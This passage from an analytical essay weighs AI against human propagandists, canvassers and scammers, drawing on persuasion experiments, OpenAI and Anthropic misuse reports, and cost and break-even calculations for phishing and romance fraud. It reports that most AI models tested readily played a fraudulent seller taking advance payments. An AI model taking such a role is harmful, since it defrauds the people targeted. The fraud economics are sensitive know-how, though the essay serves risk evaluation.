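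The figures also may not apply to other campaigns. The wages and quotas are nearly all Russian, and the estimate of how much faster reviewing is than writing comes from programmers, whose work isn't much like writing political comments. Not every propaganda office wants to save money, either. Musser suggests that a private firm selling disinformation has good reason to cut costs, while a government department whose standing depends on the size of its staff may prefer to keep its writers.

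### Early evidence on quality

The cost argument holds only if AI posts are about as good as the ones they replace. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested this early on in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), but the study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations old. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from real covert campaigns, probably the work of Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. One article argued that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, the researchers compared how many people agreed with the article's main claim after reading the original, a GPT-3 version, or nothing about the topic.

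| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4 percent |
| Original propaganda | 47.4 percent |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5 percent |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6 percent |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions and examples | 46.4 percent |
| GPT-3, with better instructions and the best article on each topic | 52.7 percent |

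These percentages are shares of people, unlike the points on an attitude scale in the canvasser study. GPT-3 raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points with no human help beyond the initial set-up, and the real propaganda raised it by 23, so the AI had about 83 percent of the propagandists' effect. Adjusting for this difference would raise the cost of an AI post in the invented example from 21 cents to 25.

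A little human work narrowed the gap between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda until it was no longer statistically significant. This happened when a reviewer rejected two of the 18 articles for not making the intended claim, and also when the researchers left the articles unfiltered but gave GPT-3 better instructions and examples. The 52.7 percent in the last row probably somewhat overstates how persuasive the AI would be in practice, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, and a propagandist would not have those results before publishing.

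So a much weaker model than today's could already do this work nearly as well as the people who did it for a living. The experiment measured agreement immediately after people read an article shown to them in a survey, and did not measure how many would have come across it otherwise. It also used full articles, while Musser's model is about short posts. Spitale and colleagues tested short posts in an experiment that *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises. The 697 participants could not tell tweets by GPT-3 from tweets by real users, and they were slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them.

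### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but it belonged to a Russian influence operation and its journalists did not exist. Until September 2023, it copied stories almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly left traces of the model's use in the articles. One article from the first day had a note saying that GPT-3 had generated it, and others contained parts of the operators' instructions, such as a request for a cynical tone about the US government.

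After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before the switch. A comparison with the two slow months just before the switch would have made AI's contribution look larger. The researchers acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

Individual articles also began to mix more topics. Their average entropy, a measure that is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more topics, but the operators were also drawing on a broader set of sources. Articles about guns, crime and international news became more common. For guns and crime, the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

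Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. People found the site equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the study could have missed a small loss of quality.

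DC Weekly's output more than doubled, probably because AI gave its operators more suitable stories to publish. Only a few highly partisan outlets published articles with the right slant, but AI could translate Russian stories and add the slant to mainstream ones. It also scored articles to help decide which to use. Musser's model, in which cutting costs by two thirds would triple output, is a less likely explanation because the operators had been copying articles, not paying people to write them. Copying is cheaper than writing and perhaps no more expensive than using AI. This makes the case weaker evidence about wages, but it makes the result on persuasiveness more impressive, because the AI articles were competing with those written for RT and The Gateway Pundit, not with the work of people filling a quota.

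### Signs that this is the wrong comparison

Wack and colleagues measured how many articles the operation published, but not how many people read them. If an operation publishes 2.4 times as much but reaches the same number of people, the extra articles have added little, and writers' wages were not what limited the operation. An evaluator could check this by counting the real people who saw or shared the material before and after the switch to AI, though those counts would not show whether anyone changed their mind. Audience size matters less when the operator only wants to bury a discussion under irrelevant posts, because the volume itself does the damage.

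Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated DC Weekly's false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The operators had carefully crafted this and a dozen or so similar stories. The thousands of rewritten articles around them served mostly to make the site look genuine. If nearly all of an operation's reach comes from a handful of stories like these, the evaluator should compare the AI with the people who can invent them.

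OpenAI's reports on the operations it shut down in 2026 also complicate the comparison with cheap writers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, at least one of which produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. A hired commenter might once have done this work, and according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*, it had little or no apparent effect. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a more elaborate campaign, built around a self-described expert community in Israel, that also seems to have reached relatively few people.

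The most successful of these operations, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, depended on people. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports that Russian operators ran a false think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI placed the operation in the fifth of six impact categories, the highest rating it had given in its reports. The operators used AI mainly to write internal reports, and also to forge documents and script fake recordings. AI may well have saved them office work, but comparing it with cheap commenters would leave out most of what made the operation effective.

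These cases are only suggestive, because OpenAI can report only on operations that it caught using its own models. A propagandist who runs an open model on private computers would not appear in its reports. An operation's payroll and audience figures would be better evidence. If an office adopts AI and then cuts its writers, or keeps them and reaches far more people, wages were probably limiting the operation. If it keeps the same staff and publishes more but reaches no one new, an evaluator who compares the AI with cheap writers will overestimate the danger, even if the estimated cost per post is accurate.

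## Whether mass campaigns are limited by labour, skill or attention

If wages are not the main limit on a mass campaign, it may be better to compare AI with the advertisements, canvassing and text messages that campaigns already buy. The measure for each is the cost of changing one vote, including the cost of getting somebody to look or listen.

### AI conversations and campaign advertisements

Most experiments leave out the cost of getting people to receive a message, because they pay people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Its two survey experiments, with more than 10,000 Americans, measured the second step. In the first, some people discussed lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic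 model, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately in both groups and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later. In the second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer Claude model across three issues.

By the next study, AI was more persuasive than an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 12,988 people in August 2025 and tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On immigration, the AI conversations raised support by 20.3 points and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. The AI conversations also increased opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because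 a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

In November 2025 they tested four models on another 6,157 people, this time with no advertisement for comparison. The effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (These are again changes in the share of people who take a side, not points on an attitude scale.)

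The AI also had much more of each person's time. In the August experiment it typically wrote about 600 words per conversation, while the advertisement was over within a minute. Survey participants give that time because the researchers pay them, but a campaign would have to make people want to give it.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. They randomly matched voters with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates, and the voters knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The samples were more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026).

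The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to CBS News. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand told the news agency AFP, in an article carried by Vanguard, that roughly one in 10 respondents in those two countries switched their voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the United States.

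Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But those advertisements were tested on different audiences in different experiments, which Chen and colleagues consider a poor basis for comparison. Their own results suggest a smaller advantage for AI, whose effect was about 1.5 times the advertisement's on immigration and 2.3 times on the minimum wage.

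### The cost of a changed vote

To price the first step, Chen and colleagues tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey experiment. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. A second advertisement offered $1 for taking part and produced 102 conversations for about $264. They also worked out the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. For comparison, political practitioners told them that YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip had recently cost about $50 per thousand views. The calculation is then:

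cost per persuaded voter = cost per view or conversation ÷ share of people persuaded

If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
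| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The AI looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that 1 percent of the advertisement's effect would survive outside the experiment, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. People in an experiment have to watch an advertisement, while people at home can look away, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, and 1 percent was the lowest. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If both lost the same share of their effect, the advertisement would be 48 to 74 times cheaper, because that is how much more a conversation costs than a view.

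The chatbot also needs some reduction, though probably a smaller one, since someone who types replies is at least paying attention. The researchers acknowledge that their experimental subjects seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than the people who arrived through Meta. Also, their "persuaded voters" are people who changed their minds about a policy, which may not change how they vote.

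More persuasive models don't make up for a cost difference this large. In the later study, a conversation about the minimum wage persuaded 2.3 times as many people as an advertisement. Even at that ratio, the advertisement is 21 to 32 times cheaper per person persuaded, if both lose the same share of their effect outside the experiment.

The comparison with canvassing is much better for AI. At £140 an hour, a professional canvasser's 14-minute conversation costs about £33, not counting time spent at doors nobody opens. Running the chatbot cost Chen and colleagues about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all of the $3.68 in the table went on finding someone to talk to. So labour did limit how many political conversations a campaign could afford, and AI has almost removed that limit. Labour never limited advertising much, because one video can reach millions of viewers.

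A campaign can also run out of people willing to talk. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1 percent typed even two statements to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that the advertisement would win 57,000 votes if half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate. They warn that this figure may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people may respond less readily to a campaign. A month of YouTube advertising would win 21,000 votes even if its effect were cut by 99 percent.

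### How far covert operations spread

Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose writers had daily quotas, is a test of whether more posts mean more influence. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimate that about 32 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts in the eight months before the election.

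Most of these people saw very few Russian posts. One percent of the users in the survey accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and in the last month of the campaign the median user had no Russian posts in their feed. The average user had about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

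Reach was also very uneven among the Russian accounts, with 1 percent of them supplying 89 percent of the Russian posts that appeared in people's feeds. If AI had allowed all the other accounts to post three times as much, and each post had reached as many people as before, total exposure to Russian posts would have risen by only 22 percent. So a shortage of writers probably did not limit most of the accounts.

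The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and later changes in opinion, polarisation or voting. Their central estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that interval is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, so the study does not exclude an effect that could matter in a close state. The study was also observational and covered only Twitter, which leaves out the agency's Facebook groups and Russia's alleged hacking.

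More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which rates the covert operations it shuts down on the six-category Breakout Scale. The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. According to The Decoder, none of the operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, got past the second category. In June 2026 OpenAI placed the Chinese comments about data centres and tariffs in the first category, meaning they stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond the operation's own accounts. It rated the Russian campaign built around a false expert community at the lower end of the third category. That campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Only the false think tank in Latin America reached the fifth category.

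AI text doesn't seem to explain why some operations spread further than others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-generated posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The investigators think the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. But building a popular account takes skill, so attention and skill are not entirely separate limits. An evaluator who worries that AI could build large audiences should compare it with the people who built the Internet Research Agency's biggest groups, and measure how many real followers each can attract.

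### A million text messages

Campaigns have also used AI openly. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI system that phoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* reports that nearly all of them hung up within seconds. The calls needed almost no labour, but they failed to hold most voters' attention.

Text messages did a little better in the 2026 midterms. Tadepalli cites the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, in which only 1.7 percent of voters responded to an AI chatbot. The figure comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reports that Parsi's team sent 23,000 texts and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot.

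Tadepalli adds that 10 to 20 percent of those who responded stayed for an hour or more. This is a general claim by Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which provides AI texting, but Tadepalli presents it as describing the same campaign. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Santalucia gives the same percentages for people who exchange 10 or more texts, which might take far less than an hour.

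Even 1.7 percent may be a little high. Santalucia told CBS News that Vector had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 percent. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race the rate was about 0.9 percent, although Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the texts went to voters identified as undecided, who are presumably among the likeliest to have questions. Santalucia also told KERA News that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but the totals in the same article, 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, come to about 1 percent. The higher figure may include people who reply only to ask the campaign to stop.

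Suppose that a campaign texts a million people and does as well as Parsi's. About 17,000 reply. If Santalucia's claim is right, between 1,700 and 3,400 of them stay for at least an hour. The *Nature* study's switching rates then give a rough idea of how many change their voting intention:

| Who might switch | At the US rate, 1 in 25 | At the Canadian and Polish rate, 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17,000 who reply | 680 | 1,700 |
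| Only the 1,700 to 3,400 who stay | 68 to 136 | 170 to 340 |

The top row probably overestimates how many people the campaign wins over, because some people send one or two messages and leave. The bottom row may underestimate it, since the median conversation in the American experiment lasted only about six minutes. The two rows suggest that the campaign wins over between 68 and 1,700 people out of a million. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so 1,700 switches could decide a very close race but not an ordinary one.

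At an invented price of 3 cents each, the texts cost the campaign $30,000. Running the AI for 17,000 conversations would add only $850 at Chen and colleagues' price of 5 cents each. The total is between $18 and about $450 per switched voter, depending on which figure in the table is right. That range is too wide to show whether AI texting is cheaper than advertising.

The example combines one West Virginia campaign, one firm's claim and experiments in three countries, and the people in each may differ. The voters in the experiments had agreed to take part in a study, while those who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate or want to complain. Rand cautions that voting intentions are not votes, and Vanguard reports that only a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. Some voters would otherwise have received an ordinary text, and Northeastern University's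 *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* suggests that such texts have a small effect of their own.

### The dispute over attention

Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, and considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold. Tadepalli argues that the experiments make persuasion look easier than it is. Participants volunteer for long conversations full of information, which suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they tend to trust the AI by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get people to listen before they close the door.

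The low reply rates support this argument, but persuasiveness still matters. The number of switched voters is the number of people contacted multiplied by the reply rate and the switching rate, so doubling either rate doubles the result. The argument also depends on reply rates being hard to raise, and there is some evidence that they are. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes conversations cheap for every campaign at once, voters may receive more invitations and accept fewer of them. But Alter also told CBS News that some people who would refuse to talk to a stranger on the doorstep might talk to a chatbot. If so, AI would let campaigns reach more people.

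The attention argument also assumes that the persuader has to approach people first, but many people now ask chatbots about politics on their own initiative. Stocktonia describes a case study of Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's 2026 primary for governor and came third. The case study attributes this result partly to the unflattering answers that chatbots gave voters who asked about him. The evidence that those answers lost Steyer votes looks thin, but the example shows chatbots reaching voters without any campaign contacting them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study in which chatbots presented the Republicans' economic case more coherently than the Democrats', perhaps because Republicans had stated theirs more consistently in public.

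When voters ask an AI about politics, the reply rate no longer matters, and whoever controls the model has most of the power to persuade. A campaign can influence the answers only indirectly, by changing what the model reads. Chen and colleagues worry that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. Hired writers and canvassers are poor comparisons for this threat, because the voter would otherwise have used a search engine, read the news or asked a friend.

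A large covert operation can come close to escaping notice, so people who think AI persuasion is dangerous can also argue that the best ones go unnoticed. But this is not evidence that undetected operations are effective. OpenAI learned of a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of false accounts because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit its status reports. The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and that the wider operation used AI models running on the operators' own computers.

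Tadepalli's broadest evidence is the result of the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls through a late swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence about a modest one. Polls would already have counted any voters the advertisements persuaded early in the campaign, and pollsters can miss by several points for reasons unrelated to AI. Many of the advertisements may also have replaced ordinary ones, in which case Republicans saved money on production and there was no reason to expect extra votes. The result is also weak evidence about AI conversations. Even the highest figure in the texting example, 1,700 people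 in a million, is 0.17 percent of those contacted, which is too small to detect within a four-point polling error.

A randomised trial would be a better test, but the number of people it needs depends on its design. If a campaign texted one random group of voters and left another alone, it would need survey answers from roughly 1.4 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.17-point difference. It could instead randomise only the people who reply, giving some the persuasive chatbot and others one that only answers practical questions about voting. If the persuasive chatbot changed the choice of one person in 25, about 2,500 people in each group would be enough. At Parsi's reply rate, a campaign would have to text about 300,000 voters to fill both groups, or more if some declined to answer a survey afterwards, and Vector has already sent ten times as many texts.

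## Targeted manipulation and skilled human operatives

A fraudster may need only one person to make one payment. A spy needs one official to hand over secrets, and a blackmailer needs one frightened victim. Skilled operatives are therefore the natural comparison for these harms, rather than campaigns, which try to change thousands of minds slightly.

Such operatives are scarce because they have to research the target, write convincingly in the target's language, and keep up a false relationship for weeks without losing patience or contradicting themselves. Even someone who can do all this can work on only a few people at a time. AI can do the research, write in many languages and keep up long conversations very cheaply, so it could make these crimes more common even if the best operatives remain better at them. However, the main experiments did not include real operatives.

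### The 2024 spear-phishing experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people clicked a link in a phishing email. The AI models used in the study are now well out of date, but few later studies have recorded what people do rather than what they think of a message. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person then got one of four kinds of phishing email.

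| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12 percent |
| Written by human experts | 54 percent |
| Written by AI alone | 54 percent |
| Written by AI with human help | 56 percent |

For the two AI groups, software looked up public information about each person and wrote an email based on it. The information was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. Human helpers changed about half the emails in their group, usually by only a word or two.

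The tie between AI and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. With only about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be more than 25 points in either direction. The experts also wrote just one email for their whole group, about research jobs open to students from many fields, which isn't how a skilled operative would work. So the AI's individual emails did about as well as one good general email to a university audience, and an expert who had studied each target might have done better than both.

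To compare costs, the researchers also prepared emails to four people by hand. This took about 34 minutes per person, 23 of them spent on research, while the AI did the same work for about 4 cents. They then estimated whether each method would make money, assuming that a successful fraud earns $136. They had no good data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they borrowed rates from ordinary online marketing. At the middle rate, 2.35 percent, a click is worth about $3.20 to the fraudster. Their other assumptions imply the following costs:

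| | Cost per click at US wages | Cost per click at Russian wages |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $32 | $5 |
| AI alone | $1.16 | $0.26 |

On these figures, the expert loses money and the AI makes money in both countries. But at the lowest marketing rate, 0.6 percent, a click is worth only 82 cents, and even the AI loses money at US wages. The table leaves out the cost of building the AI system, which the researchers estimate at about $16,000. At Russian wages and the middle rate, a fraudster would have to email about 10,200 people to earn that back.

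The calculation is somewhat unfair to the expert because it counts half an hour of labour for every expert email, although in the experiment one email served the whole group. It also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which may be where a skilled person is most useful. Heiding and colleagues make an exception for single, disruptive attacks, such as the 2016 attack on John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An attacker has little reason to save half an hour on a target that important.

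Most fraudsters would never have hired an expert. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and two of the same colleagues estimated that an attacker with a language model would pay $0.25 for a generic attempt and $0.34 for a fully automated targeted one. At those prices, someone who used to send generic messages has good reason to switch to targeted ones. In the 2024 experiment, the AI's messages had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the generic message's and the same as the expert's.

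Later work has mostly measured how convincing AI output looks or sounds. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI emails based on public social media data as somewhat more realistic than a comparison set of phishing emails, and tended to be less suspicious of the more personalised ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners could not reliably tell AI scam calls from recordings of humans. Both findings suggest people will struggle to spot AI fraud, but neither experiment tested whether more people would do what the fraudster wanted.

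### A week of conversation with an AI

A romance-investment scam takes weeks or months. The scammer befriends or courts someone online, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do the trust-building part.

For seven days, 22 participants spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment platform.

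Participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007; a gap at least this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time if there were no real difference). The AI scored especially well on emotional trust and on how connected people felt to it. Its leads on reliability and on a separate scale of online trust were not statistically significant. With the app, 46 percent did as the AI asked and 18 percent did as the human asked, or about ten people and four people.

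The trade magazine Accounting Today covered the result under the headline *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* and described the harmless app as "sketchy" (Gaetano, 2026). But the human partners were people from a university with six hours of training, not scammers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice, and that forced labour gives many of them a desperate motive to succeed.

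Another weakness of the app result is that the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so people may have just preferred one of the apps. The trust result is more convincing because every participant rated both partners, though it also compares the AI with beginners. The researchers had also asked participants to keep talking, which a real target doesn't have to do.

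Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, many of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked from scripts to find targets and build trust with them, then handed them to senior specialists who took the money. For most of the conversation, then, the human comparison is a coerced worker following a script, who has more in common with a propaganda writer filling a quota than with a skilled manipulator. Only the last stage depends on scarce skill, and the experiment did not test AI against the specialists who carry it out.

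Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to AI models, and that cost was the main barrier to full automation. AI is therefore not always cheaper than human labour, although falling AI prices may since have made it cheaper in this case.

### Which targets are worth attacking

AI's price matters because it helps determine whom a fraudster bothers to attack. An attempt pays on average if the target could lose more than the break-even value:

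break-even value = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In an invented example, a skilled human spends $20 worth of time on each attempt and succeeds half the time. An AI attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds one time in ten.

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | $20 | 50 percent | $40 |
| AI | $0.50 | 10 percent | $5 |

The AI is only a fifth as likely to succeed as the skilled human, but it makes attacks profitable against people who could lose between $5 and $40, whom the human would leave alone.

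Suppose a fraudster could take $1,000 each from 100 people in a city and $20 each from another 100,000. Without AI, the fraudster targets only the first 100, and 50 of them lose $1,000 each, or $50,000 in total. If the fraudster also uses AI to target the other 100,000, 10,000 of them lose $20 each, or $200,000 in total. The extra attempts cost $50,000, which leaves an extra profit of $150,000. The human succeeds with 50% of targets and the AI with only 10%, but comparing these rates would miss most of the harm. AI can therefore raise the risk of targeted fraud even when an expert human succeeds far more often.

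The human is still the better choice when the target could lose more than $48.75. If the target could lose $1,000, an attempt earns $480 on average with the human and $99.50 with the AI. The fraudster could make many AI attempts for the price of one human attempt, but a clumsy first attempt may put the target on guard.

Real AI attempts can cost much less than 50 cents. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play the seller in a small marketplace fraud, in which the buyer pays $35 or $70 in advance for a delivery that never comes. Of 1,200 conversations, 61 percent ended in a payment, and running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Squire notes that the cost of paying people to talk to victims has traditionally limited this kind of fraud.

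The 61 percent success rate is weak evidence about real victims, because AI models also played the buyers and were instructed to want the item. Squire does not present the success rates as comparable to those for real people. The cost is more informative. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents, so even if only one real buyer in 1,000 paid $35, the conversations would cost about $15 per payment. A real fraudster would also need accounts, listings and a way to move the money.

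The models also differed in how often they took part. Eight of the ten played the seller in nearly every conversation, but xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually played the seller but let the buyer pay on delivery, so it took money in only 25 of its 120 conversations. How much AI adds to this fraud therefore depends partly on which models a fraudster can get.

### AI in real scam operations

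Recorded cases mostly show people and AI sharing the work. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, and that the networks repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to create false identities and to write and translate messages. It also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Since the network was still recruiting people to chat, it had probably not found that AI could replace them.

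Another operation that OpenAI disrupted, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, was more automated. A chatbot made the first contact, then people using ChatGPT took over and pressed the targets for money. OpenAI estimated that the scam was defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but based this mainly on the scammers' own messages and could not confirm their claims. The division of labour resembles the one Gressel and colleagues found, with people still in charge of taking the money.

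Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest recorded use of AI in conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI characters posed as real people, and users paid to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, partly for the live video calls that the AI could not do.

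A worker who sent two messages a minute for 12 hours a day would send about 20,000 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed nearly 120 such workers to replace the AI. The Myanmar division has more people than that doing this work. A large criminal organisation could therefore already have run conversations on this scale, but the AI let a business do so without housing, guarding or paying so many workers.

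National figures don't show how much AI has added to scam losses, because they don't show how many victims would have lost money to a human scammer anyway. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports FBI data showing that losses to romance scams rose 38 percent last year to nearly $1 billion. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Is Helping Scammers Become More Believable, Putting Retirement Savings At Risk* (2026), the FBI's report for 2025 counted more than 22,000 complaints with some connection to AI, with losses above $893 million.

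### The expert for hire and the novice on their own

The added risk from AI also depends on who the attacker is. The baseline may be an expert if the attacker could have hired one, or what the attacker would have managed alone if they are unskilled and could hire nobody.

The expert baseline suits a government or a rich gang, which already has skilled people or can pay for them. The evidence that AI adds skill beyond that of experts is weak, because AI has matched experts at getting targets to click but has not yet been tested against them in a longer deception. AI mainly adds the capacity to work on more targets.

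Many criminals can't hire an expert con artist at a price they can afford. Con artists don't advertise, an employer has no easy way to check their skill, and they may steal the money or the target. Comparing AI with experts therefore makes it look safer than it is in these criminals' hands.

Comparing AI with a novice avoids this mistake. Suppose a novice in the invented example also spends $20 worth of time per attempt but succeeds only once in 50 tries. The novice needs targets who could lose more than $1,000. AI lowers that threshold to $5, a much bigger change than the expert's drop from $40.

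Some scammers appear to use AI to make up for missing skill. OpenAI found members of one operation pasting messages, apparently from targets, into ChatGPT and asking it to reply as their false persona. Anthropic concludes more broadly that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks, but its evidence comes from hacking, where AI supplies technical knowledge and not the ability to win someone's trust.

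The experiments don't show how much a beginner gains, either. Human experts wrote the instructions for Heiding and colleagues' AI, and the researchers estimate that building the system took 260 hours. Gressel and colleagues built an elaborate agent to manage memory and timing. A beginner with an ordinary chatbot might do much worse. Squire's test is closer to what a beginner would do because it used a short, plain instruction, but it had no human targets. But a beginner may not need to build anything. Anthropic mentions a 2025 case in which someone offered other scammers a ready-made bot for writing dating messages.

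For ordinary fraud, the novice is probably the better baseline, since much of the danger comes from new attackers and from targets that experts ignored. Comparing AI with novices can still exaggerate the risk if novices fail at later steps, such as moving the money. The expert is the better baseline when the target is a finance director or a senior official, because an attacker determined to reach that person would probably have found someone skilled even without AI.

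### Spies, long cons and the limits of a click

The experiments are far removed from the most serious harms, such as espionage. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that China was recruiting spies through LinkedIn and similar sites. Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts* reports that the warning reflected concern about AI flooding these sites with false job offers. China called the accusations fabricated.

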